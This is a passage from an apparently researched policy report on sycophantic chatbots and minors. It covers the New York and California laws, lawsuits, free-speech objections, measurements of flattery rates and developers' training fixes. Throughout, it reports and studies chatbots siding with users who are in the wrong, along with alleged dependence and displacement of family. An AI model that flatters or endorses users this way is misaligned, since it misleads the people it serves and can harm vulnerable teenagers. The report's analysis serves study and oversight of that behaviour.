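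| It has no audience and no peers to compare oneself with | Lowers it, because it removes one of the likeliest causes of harm on social media |
| It works just as well if no friends use it | Lowers it for a child who wants to stop, but raises it for one with no friends |
| Companies and outsiders can test it for flattery before release | Lowers it, but only if someone runs the tests and acts on them |

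If the 14-year-old posted her version of the lunch on Instagram, Ella might reply with her own version, and a mutual friend might say that the group chat was unfair. Others might be cruel. A flattering chatbot gives the girl no disagreement, whereas social media gives teenagers plenty, although much of it is coercive and does nobody any good.

An advantage of chatbots, though, is that they have no audience. If Facebook made students at American colleges unhappier by making them compare themselves with each other, a chatbot should spare them that comparison. In *Withholding and withstanding judgment in the age of AI*, Fisher suggests that the two technologies may also reinforce each other. She argues that teenagers have always imagined that everyone was watching them, and that social media has made this close to true, so a chatbot that never judges becomes an appealing escape. Fisher offers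 no data on whether teenagers turn to chatbots for this reason, but the idea would explain why some prefer to confide in one. It also implies that making social media less harsh could make flattery less appealing.

Many people stay on social media mainly because their friends use it, even when they would rather leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 if others stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave.

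A chatbot has much less of this hold. If the girl stops asking a chatbot about Ella, she misses no invitations or jokes. Her parents can limit her use without cutting her off from her classmates, which weakens one of the main arguments for a national age limit. But because a chatbot works just as well without friends, it is a danger for a boy who has none. It will talk to him for as long as he likes, whereas he would find an empty Instagram account dull.

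The difference that most supports acting early is that companies can test chatbots for flattery before launch. Instagram could not have measured the effects of social comparison before launch, because they depend on what millions of users post. Flattery is a property of the chatbot itself, so a company can send a new model several thousand accounts of quarrels and count how often it takes the wrong side, much as Cheng and colleagues did from outside. Anyone with an account can also test a chatbot, whereas researchers who study social media feeds often need the company's permission. Belli points out that without a law, the company can withdraw that permission at any time.

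Such a test could detect flattery, such as a reply that endorses leaving Ella out, but it could not show whether the girl using the model loses a friend or becomes worse at apologising. Those harms could take as long to measure as the effects of social media have.

Experts told ABC News that the protections in Meta's settlement would be hard to apply to AI, since young people use social media and AI so differently. Hiding the number of likes, for instance, would not help a child who is alone with a chatbot.

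### ITIF's objection and the reply

Some critics think the comparison has already misled lawmakers. Ambrose (2026) argues this in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Corporations and foundations fund ITIF, and its donors have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sell or operate chatbots. This funding is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

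Ambrose argues that many of the nearly 100 state bills on chatbots copy measures that failed for social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and bans. She says that these measures invade adults' privacy and cut young people off from help, and that children get round them. She also thinks talk of "addiction" goes beyond the science. She would prefer parental controls, digital literacy, more research, and a setting on a child's device that signals to apps that the user is a minor. She accepts some firm rules, such as requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

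On flattery in particular, Ambrose makes four points:

- Users like it, as the *Science* experiments found, so removing it would defeat the purpose for which many people use chatbots.
- Nobody can define it well enough for a law. One user may find "please" and "thank you" polite, and another may find them sycophantic.
- Many answers don't flatter. Anthropic found sycophancy in only 9% of its own chatbot's answers.
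- Parents could decide how much of it their children get.

The early results from Australia support her doubts about age limits, though they don't show whether the limits are a bad idea or just poorly enforced. She is also probably right about warning labels, which did little to protect adults from a flattering chatbot in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. But a rule against flattery is a different kind of measure. It doesn't require keeping children out or hiding topics from them, since a chatbot can discuss a quarrel at length without siding with the user.

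Ambrose's claim about what users want is weaker than it looks, because the *Science* experiments compared flattery only with disapproval. When adults in a later experiment could pick a neutral or a challenging chatbot instead, nearly half did. People can also like something that is bad for them. Ambrose compares flattery to the algorithms that rank social media posts, which many users preferred to a chronological feed when Meta offered them the choice. In a 2023 experiment in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The algorithm held users' attention, but that doesn't show that it benefited them. The small effect on attitudes does give some support to Ambrose's view that critics blame algorithms for too much.

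Defining sycophancy is a more serious difficulty. Her example of "please" and "thank you" is easy to answer, because courtesy isn't endorsement, but a reply to a one-sided story is much harder to judge. A regulator could avoid ruling on single replies by testing a chatbot on many quarrels that have an agreed answer and limiting how often it is sycophantic overall, but people would still have to agree on the answers.

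Either side could use the 9% figure. At that rate, a teenager who asked for advice once a week would get about five sycophantic answers a year, which doesn't sound like a crisis. But the figure describes one company's chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues found large differences between companies. If some companies can keep flattery low, it would be possible for the others to meet a limit on it.

Some supporters of regulation agree with Ambrose that the measures used for social media are insufficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* makes this argument and proposes that, by default, chatbots should not act like people when they talk to minors. This could reduce minors' attachment to chatbots, but an impersonal chatbot can still flatter them.

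Parental controls have a similar gap. A parent who worries about sexual content may look for a setting that blocks it, but few would think to look for one that makes a chatbot disagree with their child more often. The flattery control Ambrose suggests would therefore protect more children if companies turned it on by default for minors and let parents turn it off, as the British code does with privacy.

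## Laws and lawsuits on flattering chatbots and minors

From 1 January 2027, a New York law will prohibit chatbots from flattering anyone under 18, and a milder California rule will follow in July. Most other rules on chatbots and children deal with suicide, self-harm and sexual content, largely because lawmakers were responding to deaths that families blamed on chatbots. They do not cover a chatbot that takes a child's side in an ordinary quarrel.

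### What New York prohibits

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026. She developed it with the state's attorney general and Common Sense Media, according to a New York State Senate press release. The Assembly passed it unanimously in June despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October.

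New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines "covered AI companion" to include any generative AI system that people write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini as well as companion apps.

The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot has one of these features if, at any point in a conversation, it does any of the following:

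- suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal
- produces replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user"
- brings up emotions unprompted, beyond directly answering the user
- uses health information or personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
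- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
- simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages users to keep the conversations secret, isolate themselves or avoid seeking help
- puts engagement ahead of its own safety rules
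- produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit material

An operator must treat every user in New York as a minor until it has checked the user's age. Ticking a box marked "I am over 18" is not enough, though the operator can accept a user's statement that she is under 18. Until the attorney general issues more detailed rules, operators must offer more than one way to check age. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, with narrow exceptions for legal compliance.

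The law exempts customer-service chatbots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects. A homework helper that can also discuss a fight with a friend is therefore covered. The law also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

Only the attorney general can bring cases under the law, which gives families no separate right to sue. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to pay damages, give up its profits from the violation, and destroy unlawfully obtained data along with any algorithm trained on it.

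### Applying the ban to a quarrel

The law does not define flattery or sycophancy, so a court would probably use their ordinary meanings unless the attorney general defines them first. Even so, the flattering answer about the group chat, which called leaving Ella out "completely fair", would clearly break the law.

Telling a child who is being bullied "You were right to tell a teacher" should be lawful. But a company that filters replies automatically may have trouble distinguishing this reply from the same one given to a child who has lied about a classmate, and it might block both.

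How the law applies to encouragement is less clear. If a 13-year-old submits a mediocre essay, a chatbot might reply, "That's a strong opening paragraph." A teacher might write the same thing to keep him going. The law contains no threshold, such as "excessive", that would allow slightly generous praise.

The kind but challenging reply to the girl isn't flattery, yet it could still break the law in other ways:

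- "Leaving her out doesn't sound fair to me" presents a judgement as the chatbot's personal opinion.
- "Being laughed at in front of people hurts" comments on her feelings, though she asked only whether she had been fair.
- "How do you think she'll feel when she finds out?" is an emotional question that she did not ask for. The wording leaves it unclear whether the ban covers questions about other people's emotions or only about the user's own.

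A cautious company might delete all three. The girl would still learn that the chatbot had only her side of the story and that she was dragging her friends into the argument. But the chatbot would no longer acknowledge her hurt or prompt her to think about Ella's feelings.

The neutral reply would pass every test on the list, but people often take neutral replies as agreement. A company could therefore follow the law closely and still leave the girl more confident that she was right.

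The rule on personal information also has both a benefit and a drawback. Du and colleagues expect compliments based on old conversations to be especially persuasive, and the rule would prevent a chatbot from making them. But it would also prevent the chatbot from pointing out that this is the third friend the girl has fallen out with since September, unless she mentioned the others that day in the same session.

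### California's narrower rule

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of October 2025, does not address flattery. An early version would have made companies avoid "addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards", according to StateScoop. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the final law required operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If operators knew that a user was a minor, they also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual images. The founder of Common Sense Media called the result "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

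Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that year, which would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other specified harms. In his veto message, quoted in California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he asked for an approach that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature.

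Lawmakers used the ballot measure as a starting point for SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, although it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing the company (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The version of the flattery clause that the committee analysed in July defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. It prohibited such replies only if they were likely to impair the user's autonomy or decisions. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, instead requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

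The new wording is easier to apply because nobody has to prove that the chatbot flattered a child to keep her online. That claim would often be untrue, since training on ratings can produce flattery without any such aim. The word "excessive" also allows replies such as "It's good that you stopped to ask." But the July version covered validation, whereas the final one covers praise. A company could therefore argue that the reply "Yes. Your decision was justified" is allowed because it contains no praise. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot's verdict affected people's judgement, but a friendlier tone made no significant difference. California may have restricted compliments without restricting endorsement, which probably matters more in a quarrel.

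Other parts of the law address emotional dependence. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming that a special relationship lets it understand her, or discouraging breaks. By default, a child can use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time, and all of an operator's chatbots combined for up to two hours a day. The chatbot generally cannot carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent can change these settings.

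The two states differ in several ways that matter for flattery:

| | New York | California's 2026 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots covered | Nearly all that hold ongoing conversations | Those able to meet a user's social needs, with exemptions |
| Flattery | Any "flattery or sycophancy" | "Excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context |
| Operator's duty | Keep it out of conversations with minors | Take reasonable measures to prevent it |
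| Users whose age is unknown | Count as minors | Get most of the protections for children |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm (or their parents) |
| Largest penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

California also requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, then take steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors must check each company's compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that, though companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

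These assessments could show how often a chatbot sides with a child who is in the wrong, but the law doesn't clearly require them to measure this. It counts psychological harm as a risk to assess only if the harm is "severe" and reasonably foreseeable. Becoming slightly worse at apologising is unlikely to qualify. A child who sues over emotional harm must likewise show serious emotional distress.

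The evidence behind these rules also comes largely from adults. The committee cites the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues to explain the dangers of sycophancy. It also quotes a letter from 42 state attorneys general, which makes a legal argument rather than presenting a finding about children. In it, they told AI developers that sycophantic and delusional outputs "are dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's ability to choose freely.

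### Could Washington override the states?

Twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). President Donald Trump had warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that they were increasingly doing so. His executive order could not cancel state laws by itself. It asked for a proposal to Congress that would override many of them but leave child-safety laws in place.

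Congress could still override the laws in New York and California. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the White House was offering to back federal online safety laws, including age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether the ban on flattery survived would depend on how broadly Congress wrote the override and whether it kept an exception for children.

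Several federal bills would protect minors more directly:

- The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).
- A Senate committee advanced four competing measures in August, some of them covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless".
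- The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and company, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports.

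The SAFE KIDS Act is the most relevant to emotional dependence. But a law on dependence would address only part of the problem with flattering chatbots, because a child can get bad advice from one she rarely uses. She can also become dependent on a chatbot that often disagrees with her. When Hochul signed New York's bill in late October, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

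### Rules outside the United States

Other governments have mostly regulated harmful content and manipulation. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the services it covers to protect children from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but not all. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the act's duties on illegal content to every chatbot. That change would not restrict flattery, because flattery is legal.

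Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that manipulate people or exploit the vulnerabilities of a particular age group. The ban applies only if a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded a lonely child to stay away from her friends for months might meet that standard, but a single wrong judgment about a group chat would not. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

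Australia has applied industry codes to companion chatbots since March 2026. They require providers to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. Like the British rules, they concern what a chatbot talks about and have little bearing on whether it sides with the user.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality, which address the worry about displacing social contact more directly. The draft would prohibit providers from designing such AI with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. It would also require a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The prohibition has the same weakness as California's July draft because it depends on design goals, and flattery is often unintended.

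### What families and states allege

Megan Garcia brought the first widely reported case in October 2024, when she sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged mainly that Character.AI's characters passed themselves off as real people and drew him into an intense, sexualised relationship. This allegation concerns false intimacy more than flattery. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, including that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

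Sycophancy plays a larger part in the case against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint lists heightened sycophancy among the features they say OpenAI designed to make users dependent on GPT-4o. They also allege that ChatGPT presented itself as understanding Adam better than his family did, which would be a severe form of displacement. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in a court filing that November that Adam had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

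The update that made GPT-4o notoriously flattering came out two weeks after Adam died, so his parents' case depends on how earlier versions behaved. Seven more lawsuits, filed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. Levy reports that they accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Such laws generally prohibit misleading customers or treating them unfairly, so states can often win without proving that a product killed anyone. These laws could therefore be better suited than a wrongful-death suit to gradual or widespread harms. The case is about two months old, and its claims are still allegations.

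Death is a very different harm from gradually losing practice at dealing with people, and a much rarer one. The lawsuits by families concern a small number of people, most of whom were in serious distress and used a chatbot intensively. Far more young people discuss personal problems with AI, and nearly all will come to no such harm. Even if the Raines prove everything they allege, their case will not show that a chatbot makes a typical 14-year-old worse at settling quarrels.

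The remedies differ too. A crisis helpline or an alert to parents might save a suicidal teenager, but a girl asking whether she was fair to Ella will trigger neither. She also could not easily sue if years of flattery left her less willing to apologise, because she could not show when the harm happened or how she would have turned out without the chatbot. The cases could still help indirectly if they make a company's internal tests of sycophancy public, much as Meta's documents informed the debate about Instagram.

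### Is "flattery" too vague to enforce?

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that New York's law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same objection about encouragement.

Large penalties make vagueness more serious. The law does not specify whether each flattering reply counts as a separate violation. If it does, the operator of a chatbot that sends a million replies to minors in New York and flatters in 1% of them could owe up to $250 million. A court would probably order far less, but the risk gives a company good reason to remove anything that might look like praise, including the modest praise that can help children with low self-esteem.

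Supporters can reply that other laws also use vague words, such as "deceptive" and "unreasonable", which regulators and courts have defined case by case. New York's attorney general can issue rules before the law takes effect, with examples of warranted and unwarranted praise. She could also avoid suing over isolated replies and focus on companies whose chatbots regularly side with children who are clearly in the wrong.

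That would solve much of the problem, but it depends on the attorney general's restraint, since New York's law covers a feature that appears "at any point" in a conversation. California's duty to take reasonable measures is easier to meet, because a company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally flatters. But New York has the better target, because "sycophancy" in ordinary use includes agreeing with someone who is wrong. Combining New York's target with California's standard would probably work better than either law.

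The objection is also much stronger for flattery than for the rest of the list, since few people would struggle to recognise a reply that encourages self-harm. New York's law allows a court to strike down one provision and keep the others, so a successful challenge to the ban on flattery would not necessarily end the protections against more serious dangers.

### Free speech

A person may lawfully tell a teenager "You were right", and the American constitution protects much speech to minors. Opponents could argue that New York's law discriminates by viewpoint, because it penalises a chatbot for agreeing too readily but not for disagreeing too readily. Courts rarely uphold such a law unless the state shows that it has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than necessary.

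Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how a challenge to a law on flattering chatbots might go. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies had found only correlations. The evidence on flattery is better in one respect, because it includes randomized experiments, but these were on adults and measured opinions and intentions over hours or weeks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. But states have long been allowed to keep pornography from children, and there is no similar tradition of restricting flattery.

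New York could reply that a chatbot's output is a product feature, not anyone's speech. The company does not believe that leaving Ella out was fair, and probably never knows its chatbot said so. In Garcia's case, the judge declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, but she left room to reconsider, and the case settled before a higher court could rule. Other judges may rule differently, since companies make choices about how their chatbots should answer.

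California's approach may be legally safer because it relies more on tests and audits than on banning particular replies, but it could still be challenged in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of the state's design code for children's websites because the code made companies write reports on how their services might harm children. An AI company could make a similar argument against the new risk assessments, though its case would be weaker if the state asked only for measurements, such as how often a chatbot endorses conduct that independent raters consider wrong.

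### Age checks for adults

A law that protects only minors has to distinguish them from adults. In New York, an operator can either remove the twelve features for everyone or offer them only to users who have proved their age. Popular AI points out that adults may therefore face age checks too.

Besides losing the flattery, an adult who refuses to verify his age would have a chatbot that could not use what he told it last week about his health or his divorce, play a fictional human character, or offer a personal opinion. Some adults value these features but will not want to give an AI company a face scan or an identity document, even if the company promises to delete it.

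New York's safeguards reduce this burden, particularly if companies offer a check that keeps users anonymous. California's method may be less intrusive for many people, because an app can get the user's age group from the phone's operating system or app store. Both systems will make mistakes. Australian children have got round the age limit for social media, which suggests that many teenagers will pass as adults.

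Unusually, a rule against flattery does not need to separate children from adults. A company could make its chatbot less sycophantic for all users without asking anyone's age, because adults who are flattered less lose little of value, and many prefer it. Age checks are much harder to avoid for role-play or for sexual content, which adults can legally seek out. Putting flattery on the same list makes a fairly simple improvement depend on more contentious age checks.

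### The cost to isolated adolescents

A boy who thinks he is gay and whose parents mock gay people may have only a chatbot to confide in. New York's law would make that chatbot less warm. If he wrote only that he had eaten lunch alone again, it could respond to that, but asking how he was coping might count as an unsolicited question about his emotions. The next day, it could not mention the conversation unless he brought the subject up again.

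The law's supporters don't expect it to leave such children without help. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, reported that over 300 mental health practitioners in New York had endorsed it. The endorsements show that many clinicians think the risks of simulated friendship outweigh the benefits, but they aren't evidence of the law's effects. The law allows chatbots to respond directly to feelings a user expresses, so the boy could still say he was lonely and get a sympathetic answer. It also bans chatbots from discouraging users from seeking help, which could protect him if a chatbot steered him away from other people.

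This is a good defence of the ban on flattery, since the boy doesn't need baseless praise. It is a weaker defence of the restrictions on emotional questions and memory, which could remove useful support along with false intimacy. California's law is more careful in one respect because, unlike New York's, it states that its restrictions on replies do not prevent a chatbot from giving children information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

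A company might also respond by excluding minors. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, while still facing lawsuits from families. Excluded minors lose the chatbot's advice, conversation practice and late-night company along with its flattery. Isolated teenagers might talk to a parent or school counsellor instead, or they might lie about their age and use a service with fewer protections.

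## Making chatbots less flattering and teaching young people to notice

Newer chatbots generally flatter less than older ones, but they have been more prone to flattery when giving relationship advice. No developer seems to have published a sycophancy rate for users under 18. Companies have several ways to reduce flattery further, but building a chatbot that disagrees kindly and persuading young people to use it are harder.

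### How flattering are current models?

The best evidence on real conversations comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and used software to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether the chatbot was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

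Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, the figure Ambrose cites, but in 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones. At the 25% rate, a teenager who asked about friends once a week would have about 13 sycophantic conversations a year, rather than about five at the overall rate. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

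Claude was also sycophantic more often when users pushed back, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships. The 14-year-old would be pushing back if she answered a gentle criticism with "But you don't know what Ella's like". However, the study doesn't report users' ages, and Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18, so it provides little direct evidence about teenagers.

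*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) compared 106 models from many companies. Each answered yes-or-no questions about 20 decisions with no wrong answer, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Some older models were slightly more likely to agree when asked questions like "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked "Is Luna the better choice?" With the first wording, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less likely to agree by 39 percentage points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol by 28.

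That fix works for only one way of asking. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than with the plain question, by 24 points on average. Models also agreed far more with a hesitant "maybe?" than with "right?". Parikh warns that if companies have trained their models on questions ending in "right?", a test using such questions will make the models look better than they are.

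Agreeing about a cat's name is harmless, and a one-word answer leaves no room for tact, so models may respond differently to questions about quarrels. But if the same pattern holds, a new model might not be swayed by "It was fair to leave Ella out, right?" and still agree when told "I've decided to leave Ella out. Was that fair?"

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes six separate tests for users under 18, covering sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on all six.

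None of the six is a test of sycophancy. The closest is emotional reliance, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines as unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A chatbot could assure the girl that she had treated Ella fairly and still pass that test by telling her to talk to her mother.

### Changing what training rewards

Chatbots learn to flatter partly because raters slightly prefer agreement. A company can start to correct this by telling raters to mark down answers that side with the user without good reason, or by giving less weight to users' immediate reactions in training. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the update it withdrew in 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

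In the invented example, raters compared 100 pairs of equally good answers and picked the agreeable one 55 times, which was enough for training to raise the chatbot's chance of agreeing from 50% to 88%. If new instructions led raters to pick it 50 times, training would no longer favour agreement. But if they overcorrected and picked it only 45 times, by the same calculation the chatbot would agree just 12% of the time, even though agreeing would be an equally good answer.

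Some evidence from real models suggests that this stage of training matters. Parikh tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, that its developers had published from successive stages of training. Stating a preference raised the model's agreement by 19 points before it learned from pairs of better- and worse-rated answers, and by 42 points afterwards.

Anthropic changed both the practice material and the grading. It proceeded in four steps:

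1. It identified how users push Claude into sycophancy, for example by criticising its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
2. It created artificial conversations about relationships that followed these patterns.
3. Claude wrote two replies to each.
4. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written principles for the chatbot's behaviour, so the grade did not depend on whether a user had liked the answer.

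To test newer models, Anthropic gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and presented the older models' replies as the new model's own. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so this makes it harder for them to stop being sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic points out that much else changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain all of the improvement. The test also used deliberately difficult conversations, so the result doesn't mean that the rate in ordinary use fell from 25% to 12.5%.

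An older method trains a model on artificial examples in which the user's opinion does not affect the right answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that models trained this way repeated users' opinions less often and stopped agreeing with incorrect sums. The method worked best when the researchers left out examples the model could not answer correctly. This seriously limits its use for quarrels, where often nobody knows the right answer.

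A model needs examples of kind disagreement to respond well when users describe quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested using skilled therapists' replies, but they have not tried this. One of Anthropic's examples shows what such a reply might do. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 corrected the self-criticism and still took the worry seriously. It explained that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

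### Editing the reply or the question

A company can also leave the model unchanged and edit its inputs or outputs. It could, for example, remove validating language from a reply after the model writes it, as researchers did for the neutral chatbot in the three-week trial. Doing this to the kind but challenging reply about Ella would probably delete "Being laughed at in front of people hurts" and keep the criticism.

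Rewording the user's message can also reduce sycophancy. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They reworded each question as statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."), then gave every version to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to the other wordings scored 24 percentage points higher. Convictions drew the most sycophancy.

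The team then tried three ways to reduce sycophancy when the user had not asked a question. The percentages in the table are calculated from their published estimates.

| What the researchers did | Odds of a more sycophantic score, compared with doing nothing |
| --- | --- |
| Told the model not to be sycophantic | 46% lower |
| Told the model to turn the message into a question, then answer it | 62% lower |
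| Had a separate model write the question and pass on only that | 81% lower |

Using a separate model probably worked best because the model that answered never saw the user's opinion. The opinion can be left out of general claims about couples, but nobody can judge whether it was fair to leave Ella out without hearing the story, and the story reveals which answer the girl wants. She has also already asked a question. The cat owner in Parikh's test had asked one too, and announcing a decision beforehand still raised agreement. Rewording may therefore help less with quarrels than the table suggests.

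The method could also make replies sound cold. The model had to begin by repeating the reworded message, so a child who wrote "Everyone at school hates me" might get a reply that began by asking whether everyone at school hates them. Dubois and colleagues warn that the method could reduce empathy or subtly change the user's meaning, and they recommend exceptions when people want reassurance.

### What companies do for minors

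In December 2025 OpenAI updated its rules for how its models should treat under-18s (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). Since August 2026 it has applied them through a set of teen settings. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that people get these settings automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The estimate is based partly on when people use ChatGPT and what they talk about.

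Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the settings worked unevenly in tests. Between July and September 2026, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but it still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen settings, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

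Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and receive alerts about serious danger. Testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts start working about three hours after a parent links the accounts, and some of the testers had not waited that long. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

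Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Common Sense Media had described the company's companions as "programmed to please" (quoted in Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens*, 2025) and argued that the company had a business reason to keep them that way.

| Measure | What it limits | What it does about flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's under-18 rules | Sexual and dangerous content, romantic language, claims to have feelings | Little directly, though praise may count for less if the chatbot seems less like a friend |
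| Age prediction | Which users get the teen settings | Nothing by itself |
| Parental alerts | Undetected crises | Nothing |
| Quiet hours and break reminders | Time | Reduces how much a child hears, but not how flattering each reply is |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chats | The conversation itself | Removes it, along with any useful advice |

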